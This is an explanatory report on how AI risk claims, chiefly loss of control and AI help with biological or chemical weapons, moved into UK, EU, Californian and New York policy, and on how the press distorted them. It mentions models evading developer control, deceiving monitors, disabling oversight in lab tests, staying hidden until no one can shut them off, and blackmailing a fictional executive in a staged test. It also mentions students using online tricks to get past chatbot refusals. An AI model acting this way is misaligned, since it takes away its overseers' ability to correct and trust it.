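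Tech Monitor reported that the government had modelled the taskforce on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, with authority to make decisions and investments quickly, and that Hogarth would sell his interests in AI companies. UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023) placed the project "amid warnings from experts" and quoted the extinction statement only as far as the words "global priority", leaving out its mention of pandemics and nuclear war. Ministers had committed the £100 million a month before the center published the statement, so the statement cannot have prompted the funding. It may have made Hogarth a more attractive choice, but the announcement presented him only as a leading figure in British technology.

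In June 2023, Matt Clifford, who was advising the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on setting up the taskforce, made three separate claims in a TalkTV interview, according to press coverage. He said the chance of AI wiping out humanity was "not zero", according to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). He also said that the models he expected in two years could be used to make cyber or biological weapons that could kill "many humans", though "not all humans". He described two years as at the "bullish end of the spectrum" for when AI might overtake human intelligence.

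The Independent's headline, *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser*, uses Clifford's words but leaves out "not all humans" and the fact that people would have to use the weapons. A reader could easily take it to mean that AI itself might start killing people by 2025. Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years, warns Sunak adviser* was worse. It said society might have just two years to save the world, then misreported Clifford's "not zero" chance of extinction as "zero", which made him appear to contradict himself.

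IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns* reported Clifford's objection that such headlines did not reflect his views. He also complained on Twitter about the lost nuance. As far as the public record shows, no newspaper printed a correction.

### From Bletchley to Brussels

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint declaration with the EU. The governments wrote of "serious, even catastrophic" harm but did not use the word "extinction". They gave "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as the sources of risk. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a forum post that reproduces the text, one reader gave the wording "maybe B+" because it did not mention AI taking over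 or killing everyone, but was more impressed by the number and importance of the countries that had signed.

An "issue of control" is a possible cause of extinction, but it might instead lead to a power cut or do little harm. Whatever the drafters' reasons for using the phrase, governments that disagreed about the outcome could all sign a sentence about the cause.

The new phrase also relied on a technical term, "alignment", whose meaning researchers had not settled. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a researcher warned that "key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined".

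In December 2023 EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act. The final text of its passage on systemic risk, given in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, contains all fourteen words of the Bletchley Declaration's phrase, from "potential" to "intent", in the same order. The legislators credited "international approaches" without naming the declaration. Bletchley is by far the most likely source, because the EU had endorsed this wording weeks before the agreement, although drafters sometimes copy from a shared third source.

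The legislators made the claim milder by leaving out the word "catastrophic" and describing nothing larger than a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community. They also made it more specific by adding models that copy themselves or train other models, which the declaration had not mentioned.

*Recitals*, an online guide to the Act, explains that the 180 recitals impose no obligations, although courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles that do. The articles on general-purpose models place extra obligations on companies whose models pose systemic risks, which currently means models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These articles have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, though the EU has since postponed some of the Act's other duties.

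The practical detail is in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary and is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, helped draft the chapter on safety and security. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that he was one of three chairs who wrote it with six vice-chairs.

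Bengio and the other drafters defined loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the full definition, which also lists possible sources of the risk. One of them, "misalignment with human intent or values", is a version of Bletchley's phrase. Several others are much older ideas. Good had written about self-improvement in 1965, and Bostrom and Omohundro had argued that a machine might resist changes to its goals and seek power.

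The papers that predicted such behaviour relied on premises that the code leaves out. This omission is less harmful here than in newspaper headlines, because the code calls for companies to investigate. A company can test whether its model resists modification without accepting Omohundro's reasons for expecting it to.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company that follows the code must always assess loss of control, along with weapons, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. The company estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, decides whether the level is acceptable, adds safeguards if it is not, and repeats the process until every risk is acceptable. Much therefore depends on what counts as "acceptable", and the company is the first to decide that.

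### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, lists three kinds of incident that count:

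- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The extinction statement concerned a threat to all 8 billion people, whereas California's law covers disasters that harm more than 50. An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed in committee, set the threshold at more than 100. Both figures are legislators' judgements about how large a disaster has to be before the state treats it differently from an ordinary accident, and neither follows from an argument about superintelligence.

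Even this simple threshold changed as people summarised it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) both describe it as more than 50 deaths, but the law also counts serious injuries, so an incident that killed 10 people and seriously injured 45 would qualify.

The words "single incident" exclude more from California's definition than the number does. The definition would cover a model that copies itself onto outside servers and disables a hospital network, killing 60 patients. If companies and governments instead handed over one decision after another to AI systems until nobody could take them back, the definition would not apply, because there would be no incident. That would still be an existential risk, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research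 Priorities* explicitly includes "passively ceding control" in its definition of loss of control.

Legislators used the term "loss of control" twice in the law but never defined it. It appears in their list of concerns, beside hacking and biological attacks, and among the "critical safety incidents" that companies must report. The threshold for reporting loss of control is far lower, since a single injury is enough. Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. They would therefore not have to report the laboratory experiments in which models disabled their oversight.

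The duties depend on a company's size. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's figure, has to publish basic information about it and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks of using their models internally. A company may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any developer in the larger group. The law does not set a level of risk at which a company has to stop.

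New York took longer to adopt a similar law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version covered "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as Davis Wright Tremaine reported. The amended version uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

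The New York State Senate's text of the amendment shows how closely the drafters followed California. Legislators in both states wrote that advanced AI systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". California's sentence then lists malicious use, malfunctions and loss of control as causes. New York's omits this list, although the definition that follows still includes evading control.

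Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists some differences that remain: a 72-hour reporting deadline, fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services with which large developers must register. The amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size.

| Text | What could go wrong | How bad it could be |
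|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Not stated | Extinction |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Misuse, or "unintended issues of control" | "Serious, even catastrophic" harm |
| Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, 2024 | The same, plus models that copy themselves | Up to an entire city, field of activity or community |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No figure in the definition |
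| California's SB 53, September 2025 | A model evades the control of its developer or user | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | The same as California | The same as California |

The legislators' language may have come from the first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio's team published in January 2025. In the New York State Senate's announcement of the law, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the bill's supporters quote the report's warning about hacking, biological attacks and "society losing control over general-purpose AI". California's legislators had named the same three dangers in the same order, so they or their advisers had probably read the report too.

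### Extinction returns in the 2026 report

The word "extinction" returns in the second edition of that report, published in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts take seriously the possibility of "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity", but do not say whether they share that view.

They describe the disagreement in similar terms. Some experts find extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Better AI systems would count against the first of these sceptical views, but the second could still hold as long as monitoring improved just as fast.

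Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities that could help a system escape control, including long-term planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight and copying itself. To escape, a system would have to combine several of these in the right order, over a long period and outside the laboratory. They judged that no existing system could do this. AI agents reliably finished only programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, and they could not dependably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues also noted that the length of task agents can handle had been doubling about every seven months. Their evidence stops before December 2025, and the half-hour figure is already badly out of date.

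The report defines loss of control in two ways. In the executive summary, an AI system operates outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the chapter, regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The difference between extremely costly and impossible matters for emergency planning, because a response team can still act in the first case but only prevention helps in the second. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) builds its planning framework on that distinction. It adds that permanently losing control need not mean extinction.

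The European definition covers much more. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that the code of practice does not imply that the loss is irreversible. If a company could not shut down its model for one afternoon, that would arguably count as loss of control under the code but not under the international report's definition. The documents' different purposes explain this gap better than a dispute between rival camps does, since Bengio led the work on both. A regulator who waited for an irreversible loss would be too late, and so needs a broader definition.

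The August 2026 *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* widened the subject again. The Bletchley Declaration had mentioned only "unintended" problems of control, but the Singapore Consensus says that people might deliberately release a system that acts on its own. It also says that current systems do use their limited abilities to undermine control in certain situations.

### Is the legal version an improvement?

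Officials can ask whether a model has got round its developer's monitoring, and can seek a fine if the company failed to report it, whereas they have no way to inspect a company for extinction. Supporters of the new laws can fairly say that legislators achieved this without first agreeing on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Companies' safety plans were largely voluntary before SB 53, and Brookings credits the law with turning them into concrete duties for roughly five to eight companies. If the sceptics are right, the laws will have required some unnecessary paperwork from a few very rich firms.

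More precise language could also stop people from treating every malfunction as a step towards catastrophe. Stix and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, sort scenarios by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Some precautions help with all three, such as giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, so that an agent that schedules meetings cannot move money.

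Critics can answer that a risk gains standing when it enters a law, whether or not the evidence has improved. The EU's legislators wrote that international approaches had "identified" a need to pay attention to problems of control. A lawyer reading that in ten years might assume it was based on a body of findings, but the source was a diplomatic text saying that such risks "may arise". The documents also support one another less than they seem to, because Bengio signed the extinction statement, co-chaired the drafting of the European safety rules and chairs the international report, which New York legislators then quoted. The report had many contributors and reflects more than his opinion, but a legislator who finds loss of control in all these documents should not count each as a separate confirmation.

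Some experts also thought governments had their priorities in the wrong order. In reactions to the Bletchley summit collected by the Science Media Centre, one said that deepfakes in elections and biased training data were more urgent than the distant possibility of artificial general intelligence.

Loose definitions strengthen the critics' case. Stix and colleagues warn of "crying wolf", which could happen under a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The bill's definition of loss of control includes any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 300 words after its operator set a limit of 200. If officials counted such failures, they could report thousands of cases a year, and the public might panic or stop listening.

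These objections apply mainly to the recital, the legislative findings and the definitions, and are weaker against the duties themselves. A company can publish a safety plan and report injuries even if no one has proved that a catastrophe is likely. California's legislators claimed only that "there is concern" that one could happen.

People who take extinction seriously have a different complaint that is harder to answer. Reporting an incident within 15 days doesn't help if the incident kills everyone, so the American laws can reduce the risk of extinction only if smaller failures come first and companies notice them. Cohen had told MPs in 2023 that a very capable system would avoid arousing suspicion while people could still switch it off. If he was right, the most dangerous model might have no reported incidents.

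California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of the incidents it reviews, beginning on 1 January 2027. A summary with no incidents would be much harder to interpret than one with many, because it could mean that the models were safe, that companies had missed the warning signs, or that a model had hidden them.

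## AI and biological or chemical weapons

California's SB 53 lists expert-level help with a weapon first among its catastrophic incidents, ahead of a model that evades control. Weapons help is much easier to study than evasion of control, because researchers can give an AI system to some people and not to others, then compare what the two groups are able to plan. But the claim that AI could help people make such weapons reached a US presidential order in October 2023, before the best-known of these comparisons came out. By then a drug company had publicised a demonstration, students at MIT had tried an exercise with chatbots, and the head of an AI company had testified to the Senate.

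### Forty thousand molecules on a screen

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for new drugs. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to a 2021 conference to talk about how people could misuse such software. "The thought had never previously struck us," the company's Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins wrote with Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi in a March 2022 comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

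*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a later set of slides by Ekins, reproduces the comment's opening page. The company's software proposes molecules and scores them. It normally rewards a predicted effect on a disease and penalises predicted toxicity, but for this exercise the team made it reward both. In under six hours it listed 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than VX.

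Nobody made or tested the harmful candidates. Urbina and Ekins were uneasy about having run the program and decided not even to narrow down the list by computer, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. "Toxic" therefore meant that a program had predicted toxicity from data on other chemicals. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer than 40,000 candidates. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, correctly notes that the exercise established how easily people can redirect such software, but not that these particular molecules are toxic.

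King's College London, Lentzos's university, blurred that distinction in its press release, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The release describes 40,000 molecules "that were highly toxic", though it adds that nobody physically made any. The Verge's headline, which Slashdot reproduced as *AI Suggests 40,000 New Possible Chemical Weapons In Just Six Hours*, called all of them new, although some were weapons that governments had known about for decades. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the exercise in its database of AI incidents and hazards as *AI System Generates 40,000 Potential Chemical Weapons in Hours* (2022), with a notice warning readers not to treat the entry as the OECD's official view.

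Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agreed that the software was easy to reverse and thought that anyone in computational drug design already knew it. But he put the likelihood of an AI-designed chemical agent becoming a practical threat at "very, very low". A usable weapon needs many properties besides toxicity, the software could not reliably predict whether a molecule could be made at reasonable cost, and states willing to break the law already have effective chemical weapons. These are good reasons not to treat 40,000 as a measure of danger. They are weaker objections to the team's broader warning that people in the field had not thought about misuse.

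The warning reached officials within weeks. Ekins's slides list a White House briefing in March 2022 and a June talk to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials. They also list a call from the FBI and later entries for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Department of Homeland Security. Few claims about AI catastrophe have such a clear record of who heard them and when, but the slides do not show what any of these officials did as a result.

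### One hour at MIT

The drug company had used specialised software, which is mainly useful to somebody who can already make what it proposes. In June 2023, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, made a different claim, about chatbots and beginners. ("Dual-use" technology can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.)

In an exercise for an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future", three groups of three or four people without a scientific background spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses that scientists regard as possible threats, and pointed the groups to published laboratory methods and commercial suppliers. Some chatbots occasionally refused to answer, but two groups got round the refusals with tricks they found online. The third group,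 which said it was worried about laboratory leaks, received no refusals.

All three groups had chatbots, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices. No group had search engines alone, so the exercise can't show how much the chatbots added. The students had also heard experts talk about biological risks earlier in the course, which may have helped them ask good questions.

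Soice and colleagues called their work "a qualitative classroom exercise", based on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a beginner through reliably causing a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was an especially likely source of a deliberate pandemic. Smallpox would certainly cause a pandemic if somebody released it, but non-scientists could not make it, and the other three were much less certain to spread. These qualifications are in the body of the paper, but the abstract concludes that chatbots "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible", even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identify such agents.

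That same month, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) called it "an open question" whether chatbots taught people about dangerous biology better than a search engine did, but gave reasons to expect that they eventually would. A chatbot can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and mention a problem that the user did not know to ask about. A lack of understanding may be why the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to make a working biological weapon. One hypothesis is that the cult's trained virologist misunderstood a basic fact about the organism involved.

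### Amodei's two to three years

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, presented the claim to a US Senate subcommittee. The transcript, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that he divided the risks of AI into three groups: bias and misinformation, which were already present; misuse of AI for science and engineering, a medium-term risk; and truly autonomous systems that might threaten humanity, a long-term risk. His opening remarks focused on the medium-term risks, particularly those involving biology.

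Amodei said that Anthropic had spent six months studying the subject with biosecurity experts. By his account, making a biological weapon involves some steps that people cannot learn from Google or textbooks, and current AI tools could fill in some of them, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He said a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

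Amodei's forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026 and depended on AI learning the remaining steps about as easily as the first ones. This assumption is the weakest point in the argument, because the last steps might be the hardest. The senators had little way to judge it, since Amodei gave no test results in his spoken testimony.

His wording became firmer as the afternoon went on. By the second round of questions, he said the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". Near the end he urged Congress to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", and said that without restraints by then "we're going to have a really bad time".

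Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, had read the written testimony in advance. He said that "a number of you" put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less. Only Amodei gave a timeline for them in the hearing itself, and his extended to three years. Blumenthal later spoke of superhuman AI that could "on its own, develop a pandemic virus", perhaps in just a couple of years, whereas Amodei had warned about people misusing AI as a tool. Amodei replied that autonomous systems were further off, though perhaps not by much. Yoshua Bengio, another witness, said they might take a few years or a couple of decades to arrive.

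Amodei recommended safety tests before companies release new models, tighter control of the chip supply chain, and public funding for the science of measurement, which he said was "in its infancy". These recommendations depended less on the forecast than his warning did, because testing would be useful even if he was wrong about the date.

### The order of October 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Both thresholds applied until the Department of Commerce set its own.

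A company above either threshold had to report its plans, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests, including any tests of whether the model made it easier for terrorists and other non-state groups to develop biological weapons. The order had a separate section on the weapons risk. It mentioned self-replication, which is part of the loss-of-control argument, only briefly in the list of tests.

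In his 2023 executive order on AI, Biden gave Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and then report to him. The Pentagon had 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The White House science office had to draw up a framework for how companies that sell synthetic DNA should screen orders and customers, and agencies that fund biology would require researchers to buy from companies that followed it.

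The order cites no studies, so it is impossible to say whether the drug company's demonstration, the MIT exercise or Amodei's testimony influenced it. Its separate biological threshold fits Sandbrink's distinction between chatbots and biological design tools, but would not have covered anything like the original demonstration. Scientific American reports that the team needed only a 2015 Mac and less than six hours. Even at a trillion calculations a second, six hours comes to about 2 × 10^16 calculations, roughly one five-millionth of the threshold. The drafters were regulating large future models, and computing power is a poor guide to what a small, specialised model can do.

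The order was also less strict than some descriptions of it suggest. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) described it as requiring tests to ensure that nobody could use the most advanced AI tools to make a biological or nuclear weapon. The order required companies to report results but did not set a standard that a model had to pass.

President Trump revoked the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* in January 2025, and AGORA lists it as defunct. By the end of that year, SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both addressed the same risk, that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons.

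### Adding a comparison group

Mouton and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, ran a study with the internet-only comparison group that the MIT exercise had lacked. They recruited 15 teams of three and asked each to play a group planning a biological attack, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Four teams had only the internet, while the other 11 also had one of two AI chatbots, in versions from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

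Four biology experts and four security experts scored every plan from 1 to 9, once for whether the biology would work and once for whether the operation would. The researchers combined the two scores by multiplying them and taking the square root. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations got 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5. This method is sensible because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails.

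The plans from teams with chatbots were not significantly better than those from teams without them. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the chatbots of the time could not usefully help plan a biological attack. They added that they had not measured how far short the chatbots fell, and recommended watching later models.

The study's main comparison was between four internet-only teams and eight otherwise similar teams with chatbots, so it could have detected only a large effect. If teams' scores typically varied by 1.5 points for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the members' skills, the gap between the two groups would have to reach about 2 points to be statistically significant. The study would usually miss a real benefit of 1 point. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between team members probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot.

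Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes the RAND team as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state group. That is a stronger claim than "no statistically significant difference", just as "highly toxic" was a stronger claim than "predicted to be toxic". People who wanted to play down the risk could now repeat a finding without its qualifications, as people who wanted to publicise the risk had already done.

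OpenAI released a larger study on 31 January 2024. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation*, it had 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. The researchers randomly assigned people in each half to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The tasks covered the whole process of creating a biological threat. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. Walsh thought both studies' conclusions might be overstated.

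In early 2024, the evidence counted against the stronger claim that chatbots had already made these weapons accessible to beginners, but not against Amodei's forecast about future models.

### Stronger models, stronger results

By 2025 companies were less confident that their models were harmless. Bengio and colleagues write in their 2026 report that several developers added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards were a precaution, as the tests had not shown that the models were dangerous.

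A much clearer result came in February 2026, when *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that access to language models substantially improved novices' performance on several sets of biology tasks, often to expert level or above. The models' safeguards did not meaningfully hinder them. The researchers observed that refusing a dangerous question often worked less well than giving a plausible but wrong answer, which can lead someone to a dead end while making them more confident. They suggested that wrong answers might deter misuse better, but such answers would also mislead a vaccine researcher if a chatbot mistook them for a terrorist.

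"In silico" means the participants did the tasks on a computer. Working with living viruses also takes materials, equipment and manual skill. Biologists have long argued that much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't easily write down. If they are right, a novice who matches experts on computer tasks may still fail in the laboratory.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, think the objection that amateurs lack tacit knowledge gives false comfort. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb, as well as past efforts to document how to produce viruses. The Norwegian case shows that the need for tacit knowledge will not stop every determined amateur. It is weaker evidence about AI and biology, because making explosives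 requires different skills from growing a virus, and the attack took place in 2011, long before modern chatbots.

Later evidence has therefore strengthened the claim that chatbots can give beginners expert help, which was little more than a guess when the MIT students did their exercise. The February 2026 study appeared within the period Amodei had named and fits the direction of his forecast. It does not show that AI can supply "all the missing pieces", because its participants did not have to make anything. The later studies did not test the 40,000 molecules and give no reason to think them more dangerous than they were in 2022.

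None of this work supports the further claim that AI-assisted weapons could cause human extinction. Soice and colleagues wrote about more people becoming able to kill tens of millions. An attack on that scale would be among the worst disasters in history but would leave most of humanity alive. A politician who cites these studies as evidence of an existential risk needs an additional argument.

### Thin evidence and interested parties

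Some experts objected from the start that the evidence was too weak to justify regulation. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory. She argued that the controls the drug company's team proposed could be premature without evidence that the technology could readily help someone develop a weapon. Von Csefalvay feared that the publicity would lead to rules that obstructed honest researchers without stopping a determined government.

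The early evidence was also hard for outsiders to check. According to Ekins, the journal's editor and reviewers cut details from the 2022 comment even after its authors had censored it. Amodei described Anthropic's study only in outline. The omissions were justified, since nobody should publish instructions for a weapon, but they meant the public had to take the most alarming parts on trust.

Critics also say that people with a cause or a product funded or conducted the research. This criticism has some basis. Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the MIT exercise, was affiliated with SecureBio and the SecureDNA Foundation, and the paper recommends screening all synthetic DNA. Anthropic competes with companies that would have to pass the tests Amodei wanted. The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development, was a partner in the 2025 roundtable behind the Federation of American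 Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026).

The criticism fits other parts of the record badly. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals sells AI for drug discovery and had nothing obvious to gain from frightening people about it, and the US National Institutes of Health had helped to fund its software. OpenAI had a commercial reason to find that GPT-4 gave no help in creating biological threats, yet reported that it might give a little. Some people worried about AI also publicised results that went against their concerns. One of them, who had passed on earlier warnings in a newsletter, wrote a post on the Effective Altruism Forum called *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* and thought it important to "boost this negative result". A study's funding is a reason to examine its methods, and the MIT study's lack of a comparison group would be a serious flaw whoever had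 paid for it.

### Why officials could act on it

Officials already had reasons to worry about biological and chemical weapons. Governments had banned them by treaty decades earlier, terrorists had tried to use them, and Covid-19 had recently shown how much harm a virus can do. The only new premise was that AI might give more people the knowledge to make them. Officials have to accept disputed premises about machines' goals and resistance to correction before they can take loss of control equally seriously.

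The government already had experts on these weapons at Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the Department of Energy, so Biden could give the work to them. It had no equivalent office for machines that resist shutdown. Some of the bodies on Ekins's list, such as the Australia Group and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, had been working against chemical and biological weapons long before ChatGPT existed.

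Some of the remedies would be useful even if the claim about AI were wrong. Screening DNA orders makes it harder for a trained biologist to obtain a dangerous virus, with or without a chatbot. Soice and colleagues note that experts had recognised the importance of universal screening since 2006, so concern about AI added a reason for an existing proposal. Because screening is useful regardless of AI, it is easier to defend, but its adoption is weak evidence that officials found the AI argument convincing.

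A company can test for this risk by comparing people who have its model with people who do not. Officials would like to know how many novices could build a real weapon, but researchers cannot ethically run that experiment, so every study has to use written plans, computer tasks or harmless laboratory work as a substitute. The argument over regulation has therefore become about who bears the burden of proof. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wanted evidence that the technology could readily lead to weapons before governments restricted it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* instead calls for governments and developers either to show that a model does not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to strengthen its safeguards before making it widely available.

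## A thought experiment and a staged test reported as events

Researchers who study AI and weapons have to use substitutes for the real danger, and people who retell the results can mistake a substitute for the real thing. This happened with two stories about AI systems turning on people. In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a conference about a drone that killed its operator, but the drone had never existed, even in a simulation. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models had tried to blackmail a company executive. The models did write the threats, but Anthropic's researchers had invented the executive, his company and his emails.

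### The colonel's drone

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater summarised his talk for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the military AI in the *Terminator* films.

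They wrote that "one simulated test saw" an AI-enabled drone hunt for anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each attack. In their account, the drone earned points for destroying missiles, so when the operator forbade an attack, it killed the operator. Its trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, and it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

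Robinson and Bridgewater took most of this directly from Hamilton. They quoted him as saying, "We were training it in simulation," and nothing in the quotation suggests that he was describing a hypothetical. They next described an officer who writes stories about future wars to help military planners, and clearly identified those stories as fiction.

Journalists therefore had some excuse for reporting a test. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* attributed the story to the Air Force, though its source was the society's summary of one officer's talk. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* reported that Hamilton's audience had heard details of "the test". Conservative Daily News' *US Air Force Trained A Drone With AI To Kill Targets* (2023) added a team of engineers to the story, writing that "programmers attempted a fix".

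The Air Force denied it on 2 June. "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation," its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, said in a statement (Air Force Times, 2023). She added that the Air Force had run no such simulations and that Hamilton's remarks had probably been "taken out of context".

According to PolitiFact, the society updated its summary the same day with Hamilton's explanation that he had misspoken and that the thought experiment came from outside the military. His explanation fits the published quotations better than Stefanek's, which blames the people who repeated Hamilton's words. The Guardian's *US colonel retracts comments on simulated drone attack ‘thought experiment’* (2023) traced the confusion to the society's blog post, but the post had quoted Hamilton saying that the Air Force trained the drone.

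### After the denial

Some outlets corrected the story prominently. Daily Caller News Foundation added an editor's note and rewrote its article. The War Zone inserted Hamilton's correction, although the article's web address still describes an "air force test". The Irish Times included the denial, but below a headline about a drone that "reportedly kills operator in test".

The Irish Times also assured readers that "no real person was harmed", which is true but suggests that the drone had harmed a simulated one. After the denial, ACLJ, an American conservative legal group, reassured its supporters that this had been "just a simulation". Both repeated the error that the Air Force had corrected. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* was more careful, explaining that the events had not happened in real life "or even in a real US Air Force simulation".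 Stratton and Kehrt later retold the story for the military news site The War Horse and included the correction.

The story does not seem to have entered any official record, although legislators had good opportunities to use it. On 18 July 2023, a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI in warfare. According to the transcript, the chair, Mike Gallagher, said that "everyone has seen Terminator", and Elissa Slotkin asked the witnesses what kept them up at night about military AI. One replied that he worried most about a more efficient enemy. Another mentioned autonomous Chinese drone swarms and the danger of using AI without proper guardrails, and neither brought up Hamilton's drone in reply.

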